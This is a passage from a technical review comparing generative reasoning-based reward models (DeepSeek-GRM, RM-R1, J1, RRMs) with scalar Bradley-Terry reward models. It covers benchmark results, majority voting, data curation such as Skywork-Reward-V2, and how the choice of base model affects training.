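A model can also learn to write judgments by imitating examples, so the benefit of reasoning doesn't by itself justify reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested fairly directly what reinforcement learning adds. After supervised training alone, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 68.8% on the four benchmarks, and reinforcement learning raised this to 69.9%. When they removed the example judgments and kept only the general instruction data, reinforcement learning raised the average from 66.1% to 68.7%. This gain was larger, and it brought the model almost level with the one trained on 186,000 example judgments without reinforcement learning.

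In RM-R1, the warm start alone gave an average of 79.2%. Reinforcement learning added 2 points, but it also used 64,000 pairs that the warm-started model had not seen. Chen and colleagues can partly rule out the extra data as the explanation, because they also trained a warm-started model on the correct letters with supervised learning, using the full data. Its average fell to 77.8%, and its score on RMB fell from 72.0% to 65.4%. Training on letters alone seems to have undone much of what the model had learned from the traces. The experiment doesn't show how well the model would have done if it had imitated traces for all 73,000 pairs, which would have been a fairer comparison but would have cost more.

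Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1 with EvalPlanner, an earlier recipe from Meta that used the same 22,000 pairs but trained the model with two rounds of DPO. At 8B, J1 led by 5.7 points on PPE and 11.8 on JudgeBench. At 70B, those leads shrank to 1.7 and 3.4, and EvalPlanner was slightly ahead on RewardBench, with 93.8% against 93.3%. EvalPlanner's prompt tells the model to plan its evaluation before carrying it out, but this can't explain much of the gap, because J1 scored about the same when trained with a prompt of that style. The main remaining difference is that EvalPlanner was trained offline and J1 online, and this mattered much more for the small model.

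J1 also beat the Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On JudgeBench, the 70B version of J1 scored 60.0%, against 46.0% for the distilled model of the same size. The distilled models weren't trained specifically to judge, so their lower scores suggest that general reasoning ability doesn't automatically make a good judge. The scores are weaker evidence about whether reinforcement learning beats supervised training on judgments.

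*Reward Reasoning Model* has no comparable test in its main results. DirectJudge shows the effect of the reasoning trace, and the word counts compare the trained model's style with its base model's. Neither shows how much of the trained model's accuracy came from reinforcement learning and how much the distilled base model already had.

### Repeated sampling and longer traces

Majority voting made DeepSeek-GRM, the RRMs and J1 more accurate. For DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues add up each answer's scores across samples, shuffling the answers before each sample to reduce position bias. Each sample can contain different principles, so the total reflects more points of view. Ties are also less likely, because 32 scores from 1 to 10 add up to a total between 32 and 320.

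| Model | Test | One judgment | Judgments combined | Accuracy after combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | Average of four benchmarks | 69.9% | 32 | 71.0% |
| RRM 7B | RewardBench | 82.2% | 16 | 84.8% |
| RRM 32B | RewardBench | 91.2% | 16 | 91.9% |
| J1 8B, pairwise | PPE | 59.8% | 32 | 61.3% |
| J1 70B, pairwise | PPE | 69.6% | 32 | 70.4% |
| J1 8B, pointwise | PPE | 54.5% | 32 | 60.4% |
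| J1 70B, pointwise | PPE | 57.8% | 32 | 70.0% |

Pairwise models gain between 0.7 and 2.6 points. Pointwise J1 gains far more, but it starts lower, partly because of ties in single samples. On the human votes in PPE, the 70B pointwise model scored 50.6% with one judgment and 65.1% with 32. With 32 judgments, its overall accuracy is about the same as the pairwise model's 69.6% with one.

Liu and colleagues report a larger gain for DeepSeek-GRM, 3.1 points instead of the 1.1 in the table, because they measure it from a single random sample, which averaged 67.9%. The table starts from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. Greedy decoding scores higher, so a developer who could run only one judgment would choose it. Reinforcement learning barely improved individual random samples, but it made them more useful in combination. With one sample, the model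 scored 67.8% before reinforcement learning and 67.9% after it. With eight, the scores were 69.3% and 70.6%.

The best DeepSeek-GRM result, 72.8%, required a second "meta" reward model, which estimates whether each of the 32 judgments is correct and keeps the better half for the vote. Keeping only the highest-rated judgment scored 71.5%, slightly more than a vote among all 32. The meta reward model is itself a scalar model, so more of the improvement comes from a scalar filter than from voting, even though the system is meant to show the advantage of generated judgments.

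Voting can also substitute for a larger model, according to Liu and colleagues. With 32 votes, DeepSeek-GRM scored 88.5% on RewardBench, while a version with 671 billion parameters scored 88.4% with one judgment. But the larger version was trained without reinforcement learning and on only 50,000 of the example judgments, so this comparison probably makes voting look better than it is.

Longer traces are the other way to spend computation. Chen and colleagues trained RM-R1 with limits between 512 and 8,192 tokens, and accuracy rose with the limit. The RRMs also became more accurate on RewardBench when they had more room to reason. But length isn't enough in every domain. When Liu and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at great length, to judge 300 RewardBench pairs, it scored 95.6% on reasoning and only 73.3% on safety. Its average was 84.9%, below DeepSeek-GRM's 86.0%. (Whitehouse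 and colleagues measured 90.6% for the same model on the full benchmark, so the prompt and the choice of pairs can matter as much as some of the differences between systems.)

Reasoning and voting take far more compute than scalar scoring. A pairwise J1 model that votes 32 times needs about 16,000 forward passes for one comparison, while a scalar model needs two. The compute grows with the number of answers to choose from. The RRMs can select the best of 32 answers through a knockout tournament, in which the winner of each comparison advances. That takes 31 comparisons, or 155 reasoning traces with five votes per comparison, where a scalar model would need 32 forward passes. Liu and colleagues concede that this compute limits the use of generative reward models in large-scale policy training, although sampling in parallel adds little waiting time.

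### How they compare with scalar models

All four papers report beating scalar reward models on at least some benchmarks. Most of the baselines were published models that other groups had trained on different data and usually from different base models. Most of these came out in 2024, roughly six months to a year before the papers appeared in spring 2025.

Chen and colleagues compared RM-R1 with nine published scalar models. The best RM-R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The best scalar model, INF-ORM, has 70 billion parameters and averaged 78.8%. RM-R1's lead came entirely from RM-Bench, where it scored 83.9% and INF-ORM 70.9%, with especially large gains in mathematics and code. INF-ORM was ahead by 4.2 points on RewardBench and 0.7 on RMB. Among smaller models, an 8B scalar model from Skywork averaged 77.5% and scored higher than the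 7B versions of RM-R1, which averaged 69.2% and 73.9%.

Differences in data may explain part of such gaps. Much of RM-R1's training data came from Skywork's public collection of 80,000 preference pairs. In about 30% of those pairs, Chen and colleagues found a stray formatting marker in the rejected answer but not in the chosen one. A model could learn to look for the marker instead of judging the answers, so they removed those pairs. Skywork trained its own scalar models on a version of the collection with 80,000 pairs, and those models may have learned to rely on the marker.

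*Reward Reasoning Model* compares its reward reasoning models (RRMs) with only one scalar baseline, a Skywork model built on Gemma-2-27B. The scalar model scored higher on RewardBench, with 94.3% against 91.2% for the 32B RRM. On PandaLM Test, a set of prompts and answers that people wrote and labelled, the RRM agreed with the human choice in 78.8% of cases and the scalar model in 76.6%. The RRM was far ahead at choosing among 32 candidate answers to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, where it chose correctly for 77.4% of the questions, against 55.8% for the scalar model.

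This last gap is partly due to a weak baseline. On pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same kinds of questions, an earlier version of the Skywork model scored 48.6%, slightly worse than chance, and the RRM scored 80.7%. DeepSeek's scalar model, also built on Gemma-2-27B but trained on different data, averages 66.3% on these pairs. Compared with that model, the RRM's lead would be 14 points instead of 32. Some of the remaining lead may come from the RRM's base model, which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and from the RRM's 180,000 training pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

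Whitehouse and colleagues took the scores of their three scalar baselines from other papers. On PPE, the 8B J1 model scored 59.8%, close to the 60.9% of ArmoRM, a scalar model of the same size, despite training on 22,000 synthetic pairs rather than about a million. The 70B J1 model beat DeepSeek's 27B scalar model by 69.6% to 67.5%. This lead came from the questions with checkable answers. On the human votes, the much smaller scalar model was ahead by 68.3% to 66.3%.

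Only Liu and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model for the comparison. They started from the same Gemma model as DeepSeek-GRM and used the preference data from the reinforcement-learning stage, leaving out the ratings of single answers because a Bradley-Terry loss can't use them.

| Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes with scalar filter |
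|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7% | 86.0% | 88.5% | 90.4% |
| PPE, human votes | 68.3% | 64.7% | 65.3% | 67.2% |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7% | 59.8% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| RMB | 57.9% | 69.0% | 69.7% | 70.3% |
| Average | 68.6% | 69.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |

The Bradley-Terry model scored higher than DeepSeek-GRM on both parts of PPE, even when DeepSeek-GRM used 32 filtered votes. It scored lower on RMB because of the harmlessness questions, where it picked the less harmful of two answers 51.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for DeepSeek-GRM. On helpfulness pairs, it scored 83.0% and DeepSeek-GRM 80.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that scalar models are strong in some domains and badly biased in others, while DeepSeek-GRM performs more evenly across them.

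The RewardBench figure of 81.7% for the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong, because the four category scores that Liu and colleagues report for it average 87.1%. Another scalar model in the comparison has a listed total of 87.1%, but its category scores average 81.7%, so the paper seems to have swapped the two models in one of its tables. If the totals were swapped rather than the category scores, the Bradley-Terry model's overall average would be 70.0%, level with the 69.9% that DeepSeek-GRM achieves with one judgment. DeepSeek-GRM's lead would then depend entirely on repeated sampling.

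Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-GRM trails scalar models on questions with checkable answers, where one would expect written reasoning to help most. They suggest that a scalar model may pick up hidden features of correct answers, whereas a generative model must reason well enough to check the answers thoroughly.

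## The case for the Bradley-Terry baseline

DeepSeek's comparison with its own Bradley-Terry model gave mixed results. Feng and colleagues ran a larger test with four base models, using the same preference pairs for every method. The Bradley-Terry model beat the generative models trained with GRPO in every comparison.

The four base models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The preference pairs covered three tasks:

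- Helpfulness and harmlessness: 20,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs from a public Anthropic collection of conversations.
- Instruction following: 14,407 training pairs and 784 test pairs with complicated instructions, which an outside vendor supplied with manual preference labels.
- Mathematics: 16,252 training pairs and 841 test pairs. A small mathematics model wrote the solutions, and the test problems came from two standard sets, GSM8K and MATH500.

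On each task, Feng and colleagues compared the Bradley-Terry model with pairwise and pointwise generative models trained with GRPO. They also trained GRAM, which outputs a single letter for the better answer and no reasoning. None of the models had a warm start. At test time, each generative model produced one judgment by greedy decoding, and pairwise models were tested on every pair in both orders. The table shows the average accuracy over the two orders, in percent.

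| Task | Base model | Bradley-Terry | GRAM (letter only) | GRPO, pairwise | GRPO, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Qwen2.5 3B | 67.1 | 67.4 | 61.0 | 54.9 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.7 | 59.3 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 69.2 | 68.7 | 63.2 | 55.8 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 | 67.1 | 65.3 | 58.7 |
| Instruction following | Qwen2.5 3B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 51.1 | 50.0 |
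| | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.7 | 50.2 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 58.7 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 50.0 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 3B | 76.3 | 74.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 84.5 | 81.0 | 53.7 | 52.4 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.2 | 72.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 71.9 | 50.2 | 58.4 |

The Bradley-Terry model led the pairwise GRPO model by 2 to 6 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 6 to 10 on instruction following, and 26 to 31 on mathematics. With 1,000 test pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest lead could be due to chance. A large lead is also unlikely on helpfulness and harmlessness, because the Bradley-Terry models already score close to 70%, which is about the most that annotator disagreement allows on older preference collections.

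The mathematics result is surprising because written reasoning should help most when checking a solution. GRAM also reads both answers together and names the winner in text, yet it scored between 71.9% and 81.0% from the same base models. The pairwise format and the written verdict therefore cannot explain why the GRPO models did so badly. The problem arose when the model had to reason first and learned only from whether its verdict matched the label.

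GRAM was also close to chance on instruction following, so the pairwise format may be part of the problem there. Feng and colleagues suggest that pretraining data rarely contains texts with two rival answers, and that judging two answers together is harder than judging one.

The same small model wrote the solutions for training and for testing, so the scalar Bradley-Terry model may have predicted the labels by recognizing what the small model's mistakes tend to look like, without checking the mathematics. This works well as long as the solutions keep coming from the same source.

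The paper criticizes the agreement reward, not written reasoning. Its own method, which keeps the reasoning but trains it with an objective derived from the Bradley-Terry model, beat the plain Bradley-Terry model in all twelve comparisons, by 1.3 to 9.1 points.

### Objections to the test

Raising scores below 50% to 50% works against Feng and colleagues, because it can only have raised the generative models' scores, and eight of the 24 GRPO scores in the table are exactly 50.0%. But the rule hides why a model failed. A model that often omits its verdict ends up at 50.0%, and so does one that formats its output perfectly but always picks the first answer. A pointwise model can also end up at 50.0% because of ties. If it gives both answers the same score in a quarter of pairs, as the untrained J1 model did, and ranks 65% of the other pairs correctly, its accuracy is 49% when ties count as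 errors, even though it has learned something about which answers are better.

The lack of voting is a fairer complaint, since several of these systems were designed for repeated sampling. Feng and colleagues left it out because generative models already need more compute per judgment. But voting would not have changed the overall result. Using 32 votes added 1.5 points to the 8B pairwise J1 model. The same gain here would close most of the smallest gap between the pairwise and Bradley-Terry models, which is on helpfulness and harmlessness with Llama 3.1, but would make almost no difference in mathematics. The pointwise models trail by at least 7 points everywhere, more than the 8B pointwise J1 model gained from voting.

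A more serious objection is that the generative models had no warm start. Small models that have never practised judging may fail because they get the format wrong, before the quality of their judgments can be tested. Feng and colleagues tested this objection with the official 7B version of RM-R1, which was built from the same Qwen2.5 model and had both a warm start and reinforcement learning. They evaluated it without changes and again after further training on each of the three tasks.

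| Model, all from Qwen2.5 7B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, pairwise | 64.7% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| RM-R1, official version | 62.7% | 52.2% | 55.0% |
| RM-R1, after further training | 62.7% | 52.2% | 55.9% |
| Bradley-Terry | 67.9% | 58.7% | 84.5% |

RM-R1 did no better overall than the model without a warm start, which counts against the warm-start objection. It also counts against the suspicion that Feng and colleagues trained the rival method badly, because they didn't train the official version of RM-R1. The result doesn't bear on voting or larger models.

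However, the check is weak evidence that no further training could have helped. Two of the three scores stayed the same to the last decimal, which suggests that the extra training hardly changed the model's verdicts.

RM-R1's 55.0% in mathematics is also hard to reconcile with its 7B versions' averages of around 70% on three benchmarks, two of which include mathematics. The prompt may partly explain this. In training, this version was prompted to solve a reasoning problem itself before comparing the answers. In the pairwise prompt they print, Feng and colleagues ask only for a comparative analysis and a letter. They deliberately left out rubrics to avoid giving the model too much prior knowledge. If RM-R1 received the same prompt, it had to judge without the procedure it had learned.

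J1's results are another reason to doubt that the agreement reward must fail on small models. Its 8B version, also trained from Llama 3.1 without a warm start, scored 85.7% on RewardBench. The pairwise model that Feng and colleagues trained from the same base scored 65.3%, 53.4% and 50.2% on their three tasks. Those tasks differ from RewardBench and may well be harder, but the model's chance-level score on school mathematics probably reflects the prompt, the data or the training settings as well as the reward.

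Then there is the matter of who ran the test. Feng and colleagues were promoting their own method, and authors usually put more effort into tuning their own method than its rivals. The Bradley-Terry model was one of those rivals too, so they had no simple motive to favour it over GRPO. Still, their thesis is that training should keep the Bradley-Terry form, and a strong Bradley-Terry baseline with weak GRPO models fits it nicely. They did make some effort on behalf of the pointwise model, trying several score tags to reduce formatting errors. (The paper's tables also disagree about the scores of its own method with Qwen2.5 7B, which are 61.4% and 85.4% on the last two tasks in one table and 60.1% and 87.6% in another. The Bradley-Terry scores aren't affected.)

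None of these objections would reverse the ranking in the case the test covers, a small instruction-tuned model with fewer than about 20,000 pairs per task and one judgment per comparison. A developer in that position should try the Bradley-Terry model first. The direction of the mathematics gap is more reliable than its size, and the test provides little evidence about the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models behind the best generative results.

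### Scalar models trained on 26 million pairs

Feng and colleagues kept the data fixed in their test. The other argument for the Bradley-Terry model is that poor data had limited scalar models, and that the generative models of early 2025 were outperforming weak baselines. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight scalar models from Skywork AI, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The team trained them with only the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and focused on improving the preference pairs.

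They collected 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. The first stage covered about one million pairs and combined human and machine labelling. Human annotators checked a small set under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have code executed before judging it. A scalar model trained on the machine-labelled pairs was then tested on the human-labelled ones. For each pair the model got wrong, the system fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair it got right, the system fetched fewer pairs the more confident the model was. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt, and the cycle ran eight times.

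The second stage was automated. A pair could stay unchanged if the best scalar model so far agreed with its label; otherwise, language models judged it again. A separate scalar model, trained only on pairs that people had checked, provided another filter.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork compare the resulting models' scores with published scores for several generative models. All scores are percentages, and the generative models give a single judgment unless otherwise noted in the table.

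| Model | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative* | | | | | |
| J1 8B | 85.7 | 60.3 | 59.2 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| J1 70B | 93.3 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| RM-R1 32B, distilled version | 90.9 | – | – | 83.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, 32 votes with scalar filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | – | – |
| *Scalar* | | | | | |
| Skywork-V2 0.6B, from Qwen3 | 85.2 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 |
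| Skywork-V2 8B, from Qwen3 | 93.7 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-V2 8B, from Llama 3.1 | 96.4 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 |

The 8B scalar model built on Qwen3 is about level with the 70B J1 model on RewardBench and RM-Bench and ahead of it on the other benchmarks. RM-R1 scores slightly higher than the Qwen3 model on RM-Bench. The 8B scalar model built on Llama 3.1 beats every generative model in the table on every benchmark where both have scores. The smallest scalar model, with 0.6 billion parameters, matches the 8B J1 model on two benchmarks and beats it on the other three, using one pass per answer and a tiny fraction of the compute.

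The JudgeBench column exaggerates the scalar models' lead because it scores pairwise judges such as J1 by a stricter rule. If the 70B J1 model reverses about a fifth of its verdicts on this benchmark, half credit for those pairs would raise its score from 60% to around 70%. That is not far from the Qwen3-based model's 73.4%, but still well below the Llama-based model's 80.0%.

On JudgeBench, written reasoning keeps its advantage on coding and reasoning pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to act as a judge, averaged 86.2% at its highest effort setting. It scored 100% on coding and 89.8% on reasoning, compared with 78.6% and 75.5% for the Llama-based Skywork model. Skywork, a scalar model, did better on knowledge, with 76.6% against 67.5%, and slightly better on mathematics. This is roughly what one would expect if a judge can find some errors only by working through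 the answer, while finding others depends on what it already knows.

Much of Skywork's success seems to come from its data. Its previous 8B scalar model was also built on Llama 3.1 and scored 62.9% on JudgeBench and 64.7% on RM-Bench, while the new one scored 80.0% and 92.8%. (The RM-Bench gain may be smaller, since another paper lists the older model at 72.1%.) Curation seems to have mattered, not just quantity. In an experiment with an early version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small starting set. After training on only about 290,000 curated pairs, a model already outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

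The quality of the human labels mattered a great deal. Liu and colleagues at Skywork started from a model with an average score of 71.0% and had annotators filter additional pairs in three ways. The average rose to 71.4% when the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1% when they also saw a description of the task and of what a good answer should contain, and to 74.2% with the full protocol, which included search engines and other tools. In a related experiment, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points.

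These results are strong evidence that trained scalar models perform well, but they don't clearly show that the Bradley-Terry loss is the reason. Skywork used about 100 to 1,200 times as many pairs as the reinforcement-learning stages of the generative models in the table, and the comparison includes no generative model trained on the same pairs. Skywork's data also came from more than 40 public sources, so it may contain material close to the benchmarks, which are public too.

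The recipe for the scalar model also relies on generative judges. Language models did much of the labelling, and their judgments were sampled several times and combined, first within each model and then across models. This applies majority voting when the data is prepared rather than when the reward model is used, and the scalar model learns to reproduce the result in one pass. For a developer who needs millions of scores, running the judges only once, to label the data, may be the better choice.

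In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare models trained from the same base, Qwen3 8B. They trained it on only 20,000 pairs, first to name the better answer with its first token and then, through GRPO, to reason before giving a verdict.

| Model, all from Qwen3 8B | Training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, scalar | 26 million | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% | 83.2% |
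| Wu and colleagues, immediate verdict | 20,000 | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% | 77.6% |
| Wu and colleagues, with reasoning | 20,000 | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% |

With reasoning, the model roughly matched the scalar model on less than a thousandth of the data. It was clearly ahead on RM-Bench and behind on RewardBench. Without reasoning it fell well short, so a large supply of good pairs seems to have done for the scalar model much of what reasoning did for the other. (The immediate verdict is only a stand-in for a scalar model, because it comes from reading both answers together.)

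That limits the results of Feng and colleagues, whose generative models barely beat chance on two of three tasks with about as many pairs per task as Wu and colleagues had. One obvious difference is that Wu and colleagues chose Qwen3 because it could already reason. Their supervised stage also helped, mainly by preventing breakdowns. Without it, the 8B model lost 1.7 to 4.8 points on each benchmark, and a 4B version dropped from 69.4% to 55.1% on JudgeBench because it often failed to give a clear verdict.

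### Images, video and audio

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from beyond text in *Omni-Reward*. They built both kinds of reward model and had no obvious stake in which performed better. Their benchmark contains 3,725 human-labelled pairs across nine tasks, which range from answering questions about a video to generating a 3D object. Each pair comes with a written criterion, and the reward model must judge by that criterion rather than overall quality.

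The Bradley-Terry model averaged 73.7% on pairs with a clear winner, and the generative model, trained with GRPO, averaged 69.7%. The Bradley-Terry average includes two audio tasks for which the generative model has no scores, because its base model cannot process sound. On the seven tasks they share, the Bradley-Terry model averaged 74.5% and the generative model 69.7%, which widens the lead from 4.0 to 4.8 percentage points.

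Jin and colleagues also report results with ties included, where a model may rate two answers as equally good. The Bradley-Terry model leads by 65.4% to 60.2% on this test, or 64.8% to 60.2% on the shared tasks. The test favours the Bradley-Terry model somewhat, because two answers count as tied when their scores are close enough, and the reported accuracy uses whichever threshold gives the best result. The generative model has to output ties itself, without a tuned threshold.

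The larger difficulty is that the two models differ in both base model and training set. The Bradley-Terry model started from MiniCPM-o-2.6 and was trained on all 317,000 pairs in the collection, while the generative model started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and was trained on 10,000 of them. The table gives accuracy on the seven shared tasks, without ties, before and after training. Before training, both models judged by writing a critique and a verdict.

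| | Bradley-Terry | Generative, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Training pairs | 317,000 | 10,000 |
| Base model as a prompted judge | 62.1% | 67.4% |
| After training | 74.5% | 69.7% |

The generative model therefore had the better starting point, at least as a judge, so the difference in base models cannot easily explain why it lost. The difference in data might explain it, because the generative model was trained on only about 3% of the pairs. It gained only 2.3 points from them and got worse on the two video tasks, while the Bradley-Terry model gained more than 12 points. Training the generative model on the other 307,000 pairs might have closed the gap, but it would have taken much more compute.

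The generative model did better on one task, comparing images generated from a text description, where it picked the better image in 71.2% of pairs and the Bradley-Terry model did so in 67.1%. On VL-RewardBench, a separate test of judgments about images, the Bradley-Terry model again scored higher, 76.3% to 69.6%. The Bradley-Terry model led even in that test's reasoning category, where a written analysis should help, by 60.4% to 59.0%.

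## How much the result depends on the base model

The contrast between Feng and colleagues' small generative models and Wu and colleagues' Qwen3 judge suggests that the base model matters a great deal. There are good reasons to expect it to matter more for a generative reward model than for a scalar one.

### Why a weak judge learns slowly

GRPO raises or lowers the probability of text the model has just sampled, so it can't reinforce a way of reasoning that none of the samples use. Suppose the best way to judge a certain kind of response pair is to solve the problem first, and the model does this in one sample out of 100. Only about 8% of groups of eight samples will include one that does this. In the other 92%, the update can only shift probability among worse approaches.

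Chen and colleagues give an example from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained by reinforcement learning alone. When judging the two lists of sickle-cell symptoms, it gave relevance 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30% and clarity 30%. It had no criterion for accuracy, and it chose the list with the doubtful symptoms because that list covered so many. The model with a warm start put accuracy first and chose the other list. Chen and colleagues conclude that weaker models trained by reinforcement learning alone often fail to find good criteria for chat questions, though one example can't show how often this happens.

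Luck is the other difficulty. Suppose that a trace which really checks the answers reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, and that every other trace amounts to a guess. The share of rewarded traces that did any checking then depends heavily on how good the judge already is:

| Traces that check the answers | Accuracy of the judge | Rewarded traces that checked |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52% | 9% |
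| 12% | 55% | 20% |
| 40% | 66% | 55% |
| 80% | 82% | 88% |

Real traces don't divide so neatly, but the accuracies in the middle rows are realistic. On the correctness part of PPE, Whitehouse and colleagues measured 54.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 65.7% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct before either was trained as a judge. On these assumptions, four out of five rewarded traces from the smaller model would be lucky guesses, and a little under half from the larger one. A weak judge therefore needs many more pairs before training favors traces that check the responses over lucky guesses.

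A scalar model has neither problem, because it samples nothing. Each pair gives it a gradient, and the gradient is substantial when the model can't yet tell the answers apart. The hidden state only has to contain something that goes along with the human choice, whether or not the model could express it in words. (That something may be a shortcut, such as length.)

### NVIDIA's failed start

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which changing the base model turned a failure into a success. The NVIDIA team collected 40,476 pairs of answers to general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts. Three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three judgments that agreed most and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely. This filtering makes noisy labels an unlikely explanation for the failure.

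The team first trained Bradley-Terry models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using a scaled form of the loss that had worked better for them than the plain one. They then tried to train a generative model from the same Llama model with GRPO, but this failed. They switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, which NVIDIA had made from the same Llama model by removing parts of the network, distilling it and training it on reasoning tasks. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on the full collection, with one judgment per pair for the generative models.

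| Test | Bradley-Terry, from Llama 70B | Generative, from Llama 70B | Generative, from Nemotron 49B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RM-Bench, overall** | 78.5% | 72.5% | 82.7% |
| Chat | 73.6% | 66.7% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics | 82.7% | 70.8% | 91.4% |
| Code | 66.1% | 61.0% | 75.0% |
| Safety | 91.4% | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| **JudgeBench, overall** | 68.9% | 53.4% | 75.1% |
| Knowledge | 63.0% | 54.5% | 71.4% |
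| Reasoning | 69.4% | 45.9% | 73.5% |
| Mathematics | 82.1% | 69.6% | 87.5% |
| Coding | 71.4% | 45.2% | 76.2% |

With the same base model and data, the Bradley-Terry model beat the generative one by 6 points on RM-Bench and 15.5 on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench gap would exaggerate the difference if the generative model was scored by the benchmark's usual rule for pairwise judges, which requires it to be right in both answer orders. With the reasoning model as its base, the generative model gained 10 points on RM-Bench and almost 22 on JudgeBench, and overtook the Bradley-Terry model on both. The reasoning model is the smaller of the two base models, so size can't explain the improvement. The gains were largest in mathematics, code and reasoning, while safety scores hardly changed.

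Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA attribute the generative model's lead over the scalar model to the critique it writes before scoring. Their comparison can't establish this, because they trained no Bradley-Terry model from the 49-billion-parameter reasoning model. They also don't report how well that reasoning model judges before any reward-model training, so some of the 82.7% may reflect ability it already had.

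The lead also depends on the data. The team trained Bradley-Terry models based on Llama 70B and generative models based on Nemotron 49B on each of four sets of preference pairs.

| Training pairs | RM-Bench: Bradley-Terry | RM-Bench: generative | JudgeBench: Bradley-Terry | JudgeBench: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 78.5% | 82.7% | 68.9% | 75.1% |
| General, science and code | 79.9% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
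| Multilingual only | 82.4% | 84.2% | 69.4% | 72.3% |
| HelpSteer2, an older and smaller set | 77.3% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 72.0% |

When each method uses its best data, the generative model leads the Bradley-Terry model by 1.8 points on RM-Bench and 1.4 on JudgeBench. Averaging 32 judgments widens the lead to 3.1 and 4.9 points. The generative scores vary by about 3 points at most across the four datasets, much less than they did when the base model changed. The Bradley-Terry model trained on the multilingual pairs scored 86.2% on the chat part of RM-Bench, against 77.2% for its generative counterpart. The generative model made up for this in mathematics and code, where a base model trained to reason should have an advantage.

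### The same Llama model succeeded in J1

The NVIDIA team concluded that the generative approach requires a base model that reasons before it responds. But the 70-billion-parameter version of J1 was trained without a warm start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model with which NVIDIA had failed. It scored 82.7% on RM-Bench, the same as NVIDIA's generative model built on the reasoning model. On JudgeBench, it scored 60.0% when it had to be right in both orders of the responses, and about 70% in either order alone. Both scores are well above the 53.4% from NVIDIA's failed attempt.

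So something in NVIDIA's recipe must have contributed to the failure. One difference is the reward. J1 earns 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA's model rates the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, then gives a ranking from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). It loses one point for each point by which any of these three numbers differs from the human value. For example, if people rated two answers 4 and 2 and gave a ranking of 2, an output of 4, 3 and 2 gets a reward of −1, while an output of 2, 4 and 5 gets −7.

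This reward provides more information than a right-or-wrong verdict, and a guess rarely gets the maximum reward, so luck can't be the main explanation for NVIDIA's failure. However, two of the three numbers depend on how people use a rating scale, and a model can increase its reward by learning this without getting better at comparing answers.

The 100-point penalty for outputs in the wrong format may also have caused trouble. If one of eight outputs is in the wrong format and the others have rewards between −1 and −5, GRPO gives the best correctly formatted output an advantage of about +0.44 and the worst about +0.32, so it reinforces a poor judgment nearly as strongly as a good one. Whether this happened often enough to matter depends on how many outputs had the wrong format.

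The prompt is another possible explanation. NVIDIA's prompt has instructions to analyze each answer and then give the scores, but not to solve the problem first. The J1 prompt includes a suggestion to write a reference answer where one would help. A model trained to reason tends to work through a problem even without being told to, so the omission would hurt it less. Chen and colleagues report a test that supports this explanation in the first version of their paper. When they told a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to classify each question as chat or reasoning and to solve the reasoning problems itself, its accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category after reinforcement learning rose from 90.6% to 95.8%.

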